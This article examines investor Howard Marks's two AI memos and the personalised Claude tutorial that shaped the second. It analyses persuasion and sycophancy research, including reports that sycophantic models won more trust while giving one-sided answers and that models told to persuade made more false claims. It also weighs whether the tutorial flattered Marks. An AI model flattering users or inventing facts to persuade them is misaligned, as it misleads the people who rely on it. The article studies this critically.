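# Howard Marks's change of mind about AI after a tutorial by Claude

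## Howard Marks's two memos and what changed between them

Howard Marks (born 1946) is an American investor and a co-founder of Oaktree Capital Management, a Los Angeles firm that specialises in the debt of troubled companies. On 26 February 2026 he published *AI Hurtles Ahead*, a memo to the firm's clients about artificial intelligence. He wrote that people were more likely to underestimate AI's potential than to overestimate it. He drew much of the memo from a 10,000-word tutorial written for him by Claude, an AI model developed by the American company Anthropic.

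Marks had already written at length about AI in *Is It a Bubble?* (2025), eleven weeks before the second memo. Between the two, he changed his picture of what an AI model is and raised his estimate of what the technology may do, but he kept his advice to investors word for word. His views changed much less than some journalists suggested when they described a sceptic who became a believer after asking a machine to explain itself.

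### Marks, Oaktree and the memos

Marks started in 1969 as a stock analyst at the New York bank that became Citibank. Investors at the time favored a group of large companies called the Nifty Fifty and paid high prices for their shares. By his account in Oaktree Capital's *The Insight* (2026), anyone who bought those shares on the day he started work and held them for five years lost almost everything. He drew a lesson that runs through all his later writing: "it's not what you buy, it's what you pay that matters". In 1978 he moved to the bank's bond department and began to manage high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the weaker companies that issue them may fail to repay. From 1985 he led similar work at the asset manager TCW, according to Oaktree Capital's *Howard Marks*, and in 1995 he and four colleagues founded Oaktree.

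Oaktree managed $223 billion at the end of 2025 and does its best business when other investors panic. In StationLM's *Howard Marks* (2026), the transcript of a July 2026 podcast interview, Marks recalled that Oaktree raised an $11 billion fund in 2008 and invested about $7 billion in the fifteen weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

Oaktree also has money invested in AI. Its parent, the asset manager Brookfield, had bought the last 26% of Oaktree for $3 billion by August 2026, as Echikson reported in *Brookfield Asset Management Raises Record $77B* (2026). Marks disclosed in December 2025 that Oaktree had made a few investments in data centres and that Brookfield was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure.

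Marks has published his memos since 1990, according to Oaktree Specialty Lending's *Memos from Howard Marks*, and for almost ten years nobody replied to one. The first to get a response was bubble.com, of January 2000, about what he saw as irrational behaviour in technology and internet stocks. He was careful not to forecast a crash, writing that to announce these stocks were about to fall was like standing in front of a freight train. But he felt he owed his readers the opinion that the stocks had enjoyed "a boom of colossal proportions and should be examined very skeptically", a passage that Lee quoted in *Howard Marks' 4 signs of the top* (2025). Technology shares began to collapse that spring. Marks wrote 25 years later on Oaktree Capital's website that the memo had two merits: "it was right, and it was right fast".

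His other well-known warning came in 2005–07, before the global financial crisis, when he wrote that investors had lost their fear of risk and that crazy deals had become easy to do. These two calls are a large part of why people read him. Warren Buffett has said that when he sees a memo from Marks, he reads it first, and the Museum of American Finance keeps the memos in its permanent collection, as Lichtenberg noted in *Legendary investor Howard Marks was skeptical about AI* (2026).

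Marks has noted that he had no expertise in the internet when he made his 2000 call, or in subprime mortgages when he made his 2005 call. He watched how people behaved with their money and described the folly in it. This method works without any understanding of the innovation itself, so it can't be used to judge how good the innovation is. In February 2026, though, Marks was writing largely about how good AI is. He has no record of successful calls on that kind of question and doesn't claim one, describing himself as "no techie".

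### Terms from finance and computing

The *intrinsic value* of an asset is what it is worth based on the money its owner can expect it to produce. If a share will bring its owner payments worth $100 in today's money, its intrinsic value is $100, whether its market price is $60 or $250. Marks belongs to the "value" school of investors, who try to estimate intrinsic value and buy below it. In the December memo (*Is It a Bubble?*), he wrote that over short periods, it is mostly the price relative to the value that changes, and that investor psychology drives the change.

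A *bubble* is a period in which excessive optimism pushes asset prices well above what the assets' earnings can justify. Marks argues that bubbles form around new things because people have no history to restrain their imagination. A technology can therefore do everything its admirers hope for and still be a bad investment at the going price. Readers who miss this distinction will think Marks contradicts himself when he doesn't.

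*Active investing* means choosing assets in the hope of beating the market. An index fund instead holds the shares in a list such as the S&P 500, and so earns roughly the average return at low cost. Most active investors in shares have done worse than the average, and index funds have put many of them out of work. Marks treats this as the precedent for what AI may do to his profession.

In computing, *training* is the phase when a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until the model predicts well. Marks printed Claude's plain description of it in *A Layman Thinks About AI*, the memo he published on 11 November 2026 (the November memo). Developers show the model enormous amounts of text and have it guess the next word. Each time it guesses wrong, the procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal settings, and this happens trillions of times. The rules by which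 the finished model answers a question emerge from these adjustments rather than being written by a programmer.

*Inference* is using the trained model to answer requests or do work. A *prompt* is the instructions and material that a user gives the model. An *agent* is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. A user might ask a chatbot how to analyse a company's accounts, whereas an agent given the accounts and a description of the report would write the report.

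### From December to February

When Marks visited clients in Asia and the Middle East in November 2025, they kept asking him whether AI was a bubble. His answer, a memo published on 9 December, dealt mostly with money: who would profit from AI, how heavily companies were relying on debt to build it, and whether investors' enthusiasm had become irrational. He added a postscript about jobs and told readers they could skip it, but Bloomberg's *Howard Marks Says AI Terrifying for Jobs, Queries Debt Cost* (2025), published the same day, led with it. The first press coverage of the memo therefore presented Marks as alarmed by how much AI could do, which is hard to reconcile with the later story that he had thought little of it.

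In early February 2026 Marks's son Andrew, a venture capitalist whose companies use AI and in some cases build it, told him that so much had happened that Marks had to update the memo. On 3 February many software stocks fell by about 7%, and investors began to consider what AI might do to the software industry. Two days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic each released a new model. Marks went back to the younger technologists who had helped him in the autumn, and someone suggested that he ask Claude for a tutorial on AI and how it had changed in the previous three months. His advisers helped him prepare the prompts. Claude wrote nine modules, tailored so closely to Marks's interests and past memos that he described his reaction as awe. The February memo, *AI Hurtles Ahead*, came out on the 26th, eleven weeks after the previous one.

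Marks presented the February memo as an addendum to December's, but in July he told the podcast's hosts that he had rewritten the memo entirely. His February description is more accurate. The second memo does have a new subject, the workings and recent progress of AI models, and most of its text is new. But it refers readers to the December memo on overbuilding and on AI companies that buy from each other, and it ends with a passage copied from that memo.

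### The two memos side by side

| Question | Marks, December 2025 | Marks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is an AI model? | No account of how one works | A system that synthesises data and reasons from it; thinking of it as a search engine is a mistake |
| How large is AI's potential? | Possibly one of the greatest transformational technologies of all time | More likely underestimated than overestimated |
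| Tool or replacement? | Perhaps "something of a replacement", but also "an incredible labor-saving device" | Different in kind from labour-saving devices, because it can act autonomously |
| Are prices justified? | Investors are exuberant; virtually no one can say whether irrationally so | Still open; AI investments are not necessarily cheap "or even fairly priced" |
| What should investors do? | Take a moderate position, with selectivity and prudence | The same three sentences, repeated |
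| What happens to jobs? | The outlook is "terrifying" | "I haven't changed my tune" |

The first row comes closest to a reversal. Marks wrote that the tutorial taught him not to think of a model as a search engine that fetches data and repeats it. He had pictured training as loading a model with information, but now he described it as teaching the model how to think, and compared it to how a baby's brain develops through exposure to the world.

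The evidence for his earlier view is thin, though, because it consists only of his own recollection in February. The December memo doesn't describe how a model works, and some of it is hard to square with the search-engine picture because it describes abilities that search engines don't have. He wrote that AI might be capable of taking over cognition, on which humans had so far had a monopoly. He also reported that AI already wrote code at a world-class level and that developers in many advanced software teams no longer wrote it themselves. People often know what a technology can do without understanding how it works, and Marks probably held both ideas at once because his advisers had told him what AI could do and he had never had much reason to ask how it did it.

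The change in the second row is smaller and easier to misread. In December Marks wrote that AI could be one of the greatest technologies of all time. A person can believe that without believing that people underestimate AI, and Marks did not commit himself on the second point until February, when he wrote that they probably do, "if I had to guess". He gave two reasons: AI seems amorphous and few people understand it, and many users don't know how to write a good prompt, so they never see what a model can do. Both reasons concern public opinion of the technology rather than share prices, and Marks added straight away that underestimated potential is "not the same as saying AI investments are on the bargain counter".

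Marks's February memo is firmer than December's on whether AI is a tool or a replacement, but it points the same way. In December he wrote that AI was likely to differ from earlier inventions in kind, not just in degree, and in February he dropped the "likely". He also dropped a more ordinary view from the December postscript, that AI was primarily a labour-saving device. Claude had picked out that phrase in the tutorial and told him it was right in direction but too modest in size. The February memo treats railways, computers and the internet as the labour-saving devices, and distinguishes AI from them because a user can give it a goal and let it choose the method.

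The bottom three rows barely changed. The investment advice warns equally against going "all-in" without accepting the risk of ruin and against staying "all-out". It concludes, "A moderate position, applied with selectivity and prudence, seems like the best approach." Marks told readers that he was carrying this advice forward from December, so the repetition was deliberate.

The identical wording is good evidence that nothing Marks learned from Claude gave him a reason to change course. It is weaker evidence about how much money he would now put into AI, since "a moderate position" could describe 5% of a portfolio or 30%. Marks could come to think the technology underrated and still give the same advice without being inconsistent or merely cautious, because the advice rests on the premise that no one can say definitively whether this is a bubble. A better understanding of how models work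 doesn't change that premise, and a higher opinion of the technology is a reason to buy more only if the price does not already include it.

### Marks's own account of the change

On 15 July 2026 Marks appeared on *My First Million*, a business podcast hosted by Sam Parr and Shaan Puri. They asked him how he had changed his mind about AI. He described the change more mildly, saying "I upgraded my opinion of AI and its potential", according to StationLM's transcript. His first reasons came from reading the tutorial, where he found that Claude could discuss its own strengths and weaknesses, make jokes, and put information in terms that suited him. One of the hosts had already told him that he sounded "a little seduced" in the second memo and asked whether he was approaching the subject emotionally. Marks answered that it depended on the definition of emotional.

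He then named two qualities of AI that he considered unprecedented, autonomy and unpredictability. Every earlier innovation, from the railroad to the internet, had been a tool or a way to speed up work, whereas people can give AI a job and it will figure out how to do it. This autonomy gave him what he called a nagging concern that AI may take over. As for unpredictability, he didn't think anybody knew what the future would look like, a feeling he had never had about the internet.

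Marks did not discuss AI's autonomy in the December memo, but it is the centre of the February one, where he called it the most significant thing that distinguishes AI. He had already written about unpredictability in December, saying that most people had no idea exactly what AI would be able to do or when, and that the growth of demand for it seemed totally unpredictable. He returned to the theme in an interview on 17 March 2026, listed as Bloomberg's *Howard Marks on Unpredictability, Importance and Investing in AI* (2026), where he said that AI was making the world more unpredictable than ever before.

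Autonomy also raises the estimate of what AI could be worth, since a machine that does a whole job is worth more than one that helps with it. But unpredictability widens the range of good and bad outcomes and makes it harder to tell which companies will gain. An investor who became more convinced that AI is both autonomous and unpredictable could well end up with the same moderate position he started with.

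Marks's praise for AI has kept getting stronger, though he still claims no expertise in it. In December 2025 he wrote that AI had "the potential" to be one of the greatest technologies. By the November memo, he was calling it the biggest development of our time. In the same paragraph he repeated that he was not a tech person and claimed no more than average knowledge of the subject.

### How the retellings differ from the text

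Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune five days after the February memo, said that Marks approached AI in December with "a healthy dose of skepticism" until Claude dismantled it. Marks expressed plenty of scepticism in the December memo, but it was about prices, debt and billion-dollar investments in companies without a product. He wrote that he had not met anyone who doubted that AI could be one of the biggest technological developments ever. Lichtenberg did report the cautious investment advice, and fairly questioned how far a personalised essay should persuade anybody.

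The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 went much further after the July podcast. Its short item *霍华德马克斯*, whose headline has Marks declaring that his view of AI has completely changed, said that autonomy and unpredictability had made him drop his worries about a bubble altogether. Marks said nothing like this on the podcast, and in the February memo he had written that he saw no reason to assume this wave of building would avoid the waste of earlier ones. The Week's *Howard Marks Joins Nikhil Kamath on People by WTF* (2026), a summary of an interview that May, is more accurate. It reported that Marks had changed his mind on AI and approached it with "characteristic caution".

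The retelling that matters most to investors is that AI may become a better investor than most people. Marks came close to saying this in three places but never wrote it. In a passage on AI's limitations, he concluded that AI "is capable of performing far better than most of us", but he meant ability in general. In the part on investing, he listed advantages such as AI's capacity for data and its presumed freedom from fear and greed, and concluded that "AI possesses a lot of the qualities one needs to be a good investor." The next paragraph begins with what it lacks. Later, he considered who should check AI's investment ideas before anyone acts on them, and thought that most people probably couldn't make those assessments better than AI can.

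These passages make the popular version a reasonable guess at what Marks expects for the ordinary professional. He did write that AI would probably push out people who cannot match it, much as index funds did. But although he credited AI with many of the qualities of a good investor, he did not forecast the returns it would earn. The popular version also omits his belief that some human investors will remain superior to AI. Lichtenberg reported that reservation, but wrote that AI has many of the qualities of a "phenomenal" investor, where Marks had written "good". The difference matters because Marks went on to argue in the memo that great investors are much more than fast, unemotional processors of data.

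## Whether a personalised tutorial by an AI is good evidence about AI

Most of what Marks learned about AI between December and February came from a tutorial by Claude, an AI model. His February memo quotes Claude on how AI works, how quickly it is improving and what it will do to jobs. How much other people should rely on his new opinion depends partly on how he got the tutorial and what such a tutorial can prove.

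### The making of the tutorial

In February Marks wrote that he had asked AI questions before and got answers, and the memo contains several examples of this. Perplexity, an AI search tool, gave him a definition of "generative" and a short history of the field. ChatGPT told him that a famous remark attributed to the head of IBM, about a world market for maybe five computers, was apocryphal.

The tutorial took much more preparation. Marks's son Andrew, who had pressed him to update the December memo, is a co-founder of the venture capital firm TQ Ventures. Marks gave an interview to the technology talk show TBPN on the day the February memo came out. According to a summary of the interview, TBPN Digest's *Howard Marks on market cycles, contrarian investing* (2026), he and Andrew worked out a detailed prompt together and gave it to Claude. In the memo, Marks credits "my advisers", whom he doesn't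 name, with helping him prepare the prompts. The two accounts are consistent if Andrew was one of the advisers.

Marks later asked Claude what its task had been. Claude answered that someone had designed a nine-module curriculum for him, built around the December memo and his intellectual frameworks, so that he would understand the technology well enough to write a credible addendum. Claude's instructions were to teach one module at a time, use analogies from his world, demonstrate AI's capabilities as well as describe them, and maintain the intellectual honesty his readers expect.

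Much of what Marks said awed him was in those instructions. He wrote that the tutorial read like a personal note from a friend or colleague. By his account, Claude turned themes from his past memos, such as the sea change in interest rates and the pendulum of investor psychology, into metaphors for AI. It argued logically, answered objections before he could make them, and was funny. It also gained credibility by admitting AI's limitations, "just as I might do". The prompt had included instructions to use the analogies and to be honest. Claude's summary of its task doesn't mention jokes or anticipated objections, so those may have been Claude's own contribution.

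Marks understood how much the prompt mattered and credited the tutorial's success entirely to the prompt's quality. He was less careful when he wrote that Claude had "volunteered" the limitations, including that AI still makes mistakes, can hold only so much information in working memory, and doesn't always know when it doesn't know something. These limitations are real, and he was right to report them. But a model that lists its weaknesses after being told to be honest is following an instruction, so readers shouldn't treat the list as spontaneous.

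Marks sent his updated memo to Claude for review instead of to Andrew, according to TBPN Digest. He asked Claude to be "hypercritical", but this was still a poor way to catch errors, because Claude had supplied much of the memo's content and was its main example of what AI can do. If Claude had misinformed Marks in the tutorial, it might well have missed the same mistake in the draft.

### What the tutorial demonstrates and what it only asserts

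Marks's tutorial demonstrates what Claude can write, and it also contains Claude's claims about AI in general. Both can serve as evidence, but the claims need independent support, just as a job applicant's statements about his last job still need a reference even if his letter is superb.

The tutorial shows what Claude can do, whether or not anyone trusts what it says. Claude produced 10,000 words of organised explanation fitted to Marks's ideas, and he found it good enough to quote at length to his clients. A search engine couldn't have produced this, so the tutorial was a fair reason for Marks to stop thinking of AI as a kind of search engine. He was also the person best qualified to judge one part of it, how well it represented his own ideas.

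The tutorial is still a single case, and Marks wrote about it because it had impressed him. The memo includes extracts from the tutorial but neither the full text nor the prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the tutorial's structure and argument came from the advisers. Someone with no advisers and a one-line prompt would probably get a much more ordinary tutorial.

Claude's testimony covered what stage of autonomy AI had reached in each year since 2023, how much work it could take over and how quickly demand was growing. Any of this may be true, but the quality of the writing is no evidence for it. Marks did not always keep this in mind. He introduced Claude's prediction about job losses with the words "Perhaps most authoritatively". He also wrote that he had long doubted whether AI could solve problems nobody had solved before, and was glad to have "Claude's confirmation". But the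 prompt had given Claude his memo and his frameworks, which may have revealed his view, so Claude's agreement adds little evidence.

Claude gave Marks a reason to doubt that an AI must be an authority on AI when he consulted it again for the November memo. The memo quotes its answer that people know almost perfectly how such models are built but "surprisingly little" about how they do what they do. Claude added that researchers who study the models' inner workings can explain only small slices of what goes on. Much of what a model can tell a user about AI therefore comes from what people have written about AI. A tutorial from a model is a convenient summary of that literature, but it includes the literature's errors and some of the model's own.

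Marks also used sources other than Claude. His February memo quotes three long passages from a blog post by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. In them, Shumer cites OpenAI's documentation for one of its models and the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These people know far more about AI than Marks does and were describing things they had seen at work, but they all sell AI. Claims about what the technology can do in general need support from tests by people who don't sell it.

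### Whether the tutorial charmed him

*Personalisation* means fitting a text to a reader by using what the writer knows about that person. *Sycophancy*, in AI research, is a model's tendency to produce answers that please users, whether or not the answers are right. The two often occur together but don't have to. For example, a doctor's letter about a patient's bad test results is personalised but not sycophantic.

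Lichtenberg's criticism in Fortune was about personalisation, which he pointed out is one of Claude's core product features. He said language models are extremely good at picking up a user's name, profession and likely objections and writing to suit them. He put Marks's feeling that a clever colleague had written to him down to deliberate design.

He was right that the feeling is no reason to believe the tutorial's contents. But he gave the product too much credit, because the prompt contained so much about Marks and his views that Claude hardly had to guess them. The objection also doesn't count against the tutorial as a demonstration. If the question is whether a model can write like a well-informed colleague, a text that was engineered to read that way, and does, is the evidence one would want.

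In July, a podcast host told Marks that he sounded "a little seduced". According to StationLM's transcript, the host had been rereading one of Marks's books, in which he repeatedly warns that smart people make bad decisions when they get emotional and let an idea seduce them. Marks replied by praising Claude's humour, its candour about itself and the way it tailored information to him.

This reply is a partial concession. These are good reasons to think better of what a model can write, and they come from someone who enjoyed reading about his own ideas. They give much less support to Marks's wider judgement that people underestimate AI's potential. That judgement depends on how well AI does many kinds of work for users who have no one to help them with the prompt.

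### Experiments on personalisation

Researchers have tested how much knowing about a person helps an AI model persuade them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate online against either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see personal details about the participant.

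*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The personal details were gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a side on a question such as whether the American penny should stay in circulation. Both debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted a shift towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

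Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Those are odds of 0.644 to 0.356, or about 1.81 to 1, which is the source of the study's best-known result, an 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement.

The 81% advantage in persuasion is for GPT-4 with personal details over human opponents without them, so it reflects both the personalisation and the switch from human to AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of personalisation. The estimated gain in odds is then 49%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from a 3% loss to a 128% gain.

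The original article described this smaller difference as statistically significant. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error. If personal details made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, not 4% as the article had stated. The usual cut-off for significance is 5%. The researchers attributed the uncertain result to the small number of participants in each condition.

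*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to change people's minds, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

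In some conditions the model knew the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others the researchers also trained models on such information and nine facts about each person, such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point.

Information helped far more. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

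The extra persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The falsehood of the claims doesn't seem to explain the extra persuasion, since a model explicitly told to make things up was no more convincing. It seems more likely that models asked for many facts start to include false ones, and that people respond to the number of facts without being able to tell which are wrong.

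Salvi and colleagues first presented their results as a warning about personalisation, while Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that it matters little. After the correction, their findings differ much less. The smaller study's results are consistent with no effect, so they can't rule out the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured with about 85 times as many people.

The choice of topics may explain some of the remaining difference. Salvi and colleagues left out questions that people couldn't debate without looking up data, which limited how much facts could matter and may have left more room for appeals to someone's circumstances. The British experiments used policy questions on which a model could produce many statistics.

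Neither study closely resembles Marks's case. The models had a few facts about a stranger and a few minutes to change the stranger's mind, whereas Claude had Marks's published ideas and 10,000 words to teach him. These experiments can't rule out that personalisation that deep has an effect bigger than half a point.

The experiments suggest that Lichtenberg worried about the wrong feature. Marks noticed the tutorial's friendly tone and borrowed metaphors at once, but it was also a long text full of factual claims on a subject he says he doesn't know well. In the experiments, factual claims were more persuasive than personalisation, and they also introduced errors.

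### Experiments on sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes what happens when a model takes the user's side. In one experiment, people imagined themselves in a conflict that the researchers described and read a model's reply. In another, they talked with a model about a conflict of their own. In both, some people had a sycophantic model and others a non-sycophantic one. Those who had the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The researchers concluded that anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are vulnerable or naive about technology.

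The result about repairing conflicts doesn't carry over to Marks, because a quarrel with a friend is very different from a lesson about AI. The ratings are more relevant. People gave higher ratings for quality and trustworthiness to the model that gave them the more one-sided view, so a user's satisfaction, including Marks's awe, is a poor guide to whether an answer is balanced.

The extracts in the February memo give mixed evidence on whether Claude flattered Marks. Claude praised his instincts in the December memo, told him that he had made something genuinely new out of what he learned from other investors, and explained that it was being frank about uncertainty because "your credibility depends on nuance". But it also disagreed with him on two points where a merely sycophantic tutorial would have agreed. It told him that his description of AI as a labour-saving device was too conservative,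 and it argued against the doubts he shared with sceptics about whether a model can think.

On both points, though, Claude argued for a higher opinion of AI than Marks had held. When it was modest about AI, on truly new problems, it agreed with what he already believed. This may be because his opinion in December was too low. The same pattern would also appear if the tutorial was biased towards its own subject, and the extracts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

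### Who stood to gain

Anthropic earns money when people use Claude, so it benefits when a famous investor tells his clients that the technology is real, demand for it is strong and its potential is probably underestimated. The memo contains no sign that Anthropic was involved in the tutorial, but the company trained the model that wrote it, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to what the tutorial says about AI's future.

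Andrew Marks, who urged the update and helped write the prompt, has a stake in AI's success too. He invests in companies that use or build it, which also made him a useful guide. Howard Marks consulted other technologists, but in the February memo he doesn't name them or say what they invest in.

Marks's own firm, Oaktree, also has a financial interest in AI through its data-centre investments. In December, Marks disclosed that Brookfield was putting its own money into its AI infrastructure fund, to which sovereign wealth funds and the chipmaker Nvidia had also promised capital. He did not repeat this disclosure in February, when he was more enthusiastic about AI.

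Oaktree could also gain from an AI bust, which would produce more of the troubled companies whose debt it buys. In December, Marks described how new owners might buy failed data centres for pennies on the dollar if the industry built too many. In February, he told clients that AI investments were not necessarily even fairly priced, which seems unlikely to help sell them a data-centre fund. The interests around the tutorial are a reason to check its claims more carefully, but they don't show that any particular claim is false.

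### A wrong number and a missing subject

At least one figure in the February memo needed such a check. To show how quickly AI had spread, Marks wrote that "400 million or so individuals" were already using it. The number comes at the end of a passage that draws on Perplexity, and he gives no other source for it. But in October 2025, four months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. Marks's figure might be defensible as a count of daily or paying users, but he doesn't present it as either.

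It also conflicts with Marks's previous memo, from December, which listed "One billion users already" among believers' reasons for thinking AI was different from the internet bubble. Marks did not explain why the figure given eleven weeks later was less than half that.

ChatGPT must have passed 400 million users on its way to 800 million, so the figure was probably out of date. The error understates how fast AI has spread, so it doesn't weaken Marks's argument and can't be a case of an AI exaggerating AI's success. It is the kind of factual error Marks warned about in the same memo, where he quoted the notice at the bottom of his Claude screen that users should double-check its responses.

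Marks was much more alert when Claude turned to investment. When Claude addressed whether AI was a bubble, it argued mostly that the technology was real and demand for it was growing fast. Marks saw that neither point settles whether investors are paying too much, and noted that even Claude acknowledged it "didn't say a word" about whether the prices of AI assets were appropriate. He also found a gap in Claude's argument that the shortage of computing power proved the building boom was not excessive.

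A reader who knew less about finance could easily have missed the omission, because a long and convincing case that AI is real feels like an answer to whether it is a bubble. Marks has spent his career separating an asset's merits from its price. He had no comparable experience judging claims about AI models, and he mostly took Claude's word for what it told him about them.

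## Whether an AI model thinks or only recombines

Marks took most of Claude's technical claims on trust, but he could weigh for himself its argument about whether AI can have a new idea or only rework what people have already figured out. In the February memo, he asked whether AI could see an apple fall from a tree and develop the notion of gravity. Claude answered by comparing its education with his. Nine months later, AI models provided much better evidence by proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

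### The argument for a ceiling

Claude began with the sceptics' case, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything a model learns from is text that people wrote.
2. Everything a model produces rearranges patterns in that text.
3. Rearranging old patterns cannot break new ground.
4. So there is a ceiling: a model can remix what people have worked out, but it can't go beyond it.

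On this view AI is a very talented cover band and will never be a composer.

The best-known precursor of the argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. ("Stochastic" means random.) The paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of it is about the harms of building ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. Its claim about meaning supports the idea that models rearrange patterns, but doesn't establish a limit on what they can produce that way. A chess program, for example, finds moves no one has played before without understanding what a war or a king is.

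Marks's own view of AI was close to the sceptics'. He understood it mainly as a way of predicting the next item in a series, as a phone does when it suggests the next word.

The argument depends on what "rearrange" means. Every English novel rearranges 26 letters, and every mathematical proof combines known symbols under known rules. If that counts as rearranging, then models do it, but so does everyone who produces original work. Sceptics usually mean something narrower, that a model reassembles pieces of solutions it has already seen and changes them only slightly. There would probably be a limit to what such a system could achieve. But whether AI models work this way is a question of fact, and knowing that they learned from human text doesn't answer it.

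### Claude's reply

Claude replied that everything Marks knew about investing had also come from other people. Benjamin Graham taught him about the margin of safety, which means paying well below an asset's estimated value in case the estimate is wrong. Warren Buffett taught him about quality, Charlie Munger about borrowing ideas from many disciplines, and John Kenneth Galbraith about the psychology of financial manias. Marks had combined their ideas into something new, and Claude asked how its own learning from text was structurally different.

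The reply works as a counterexample. If borrowed inputs always led to unoriginal outputs, neither Marks nor any other educated person would have ideas of their own. A sceptic therefore has to point to a difference other than the source of the inputs, such as how the learner processes them.

Claude's comparison doesn't show that the same thing happens inside a model and a person, since two learners can start from the same books and do entirely different things with them. Claude proposed a sensible test, whether a system can combine its inputs in ways that are "genuinely novel and useful", but the extracts Marks printed include no example of a model passing it. The February reply showed that the sceptics had not proved there was a ceiling, but it didn't rule one out.

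Marks called Claude's reply "completely true" and asked whether AI's way of learning was really different from a person's. But in the same paragraph he mentioned in brackets that as a young investor he had learned "from actual experience as well as the written word". That contradicts Claude's claim that all of Marks's knowledge came from others, and he didn't consider the contradiction.

### Learning from consequences

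Lichtenberg's main objection in Fortune was that Claude had never had to revise its thinking after facing the consequences of its decisions, and could not simulate that experience. According to Lichtenberg, Marks had read Graham and also applied the margin of safety in real markets, lost money, felt fear and revised his thinking.

This would be a strong objection if developers trained models only on text, but they now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For each problem, the model produces many attempts, and a program scores them, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by testing the model's code. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method in January 2025,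 when it released its model R1.

Reinforcement learning gives a model a form of consequence and revision, so Lichtenberg was wrong to say that a model can't have one. It also makes the sceptics' first premise false, because such a model learns partly from its own successes and failures, which no person wrote. Claude could have pointed this out, but in the passages Marks printed, it described training as learning from text and did not challenge the premise.

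Nobody has shown that a model feels fear, or anything else, when it gets a low score. Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can score thousands of attempts quickly and correctly, whereas Marks learned about overpaying from the collapse of the Nifty Fifty, which took about five years and happened once. And a finished model's internal numbers don't normally change when a user follows its advice and loses money. Lichtenberg's objection therefore still has force for lessons that come slowly, rarely and without a clear score.

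### A look inside a model

Marks returned to the subject in the November memo, where the first of his eleven questions was how AI does what it does. He asked Claude, which answered that researchers can explain only a small part of it.

Claude gave Marks one example of progress. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside models, had found that a model writing a rhyming poem selects the rhyme word before it writes the line. Anthropic published this experiment in March 2025. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that "rabbit" was already active inside it before it began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This change showed that the planned word was guiding the line and was not just present at the same time.

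The experiment shows a flaw in Marks's comparison of a language model to the suggested words on a phone. A model does produce its text piece by piece, but its choice of the next word can depend on a plan for a later one. The experiment is weaker evidence about originality, because rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit" isn't original and a system that only recombined old material could still plan ahead.

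### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to check whether AI can produce new results, because mathematicians keep lists of unproved statements. In 2025 the results were modest. A team that included the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

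On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A mathematician who solved one in twenty of the major open problems she was given would have no equal in history, although that rate would be low for a calculator.

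Two results in November were more famous still.

According to the *Riemann hypothesis*, which dates from 1859, the number of primes up to n differs by little more than the square root of n from the number expected if each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

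*VP ≠ VNP* is a conjecture from the late 1970s that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the very similar determinant. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's version, the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n × n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n.

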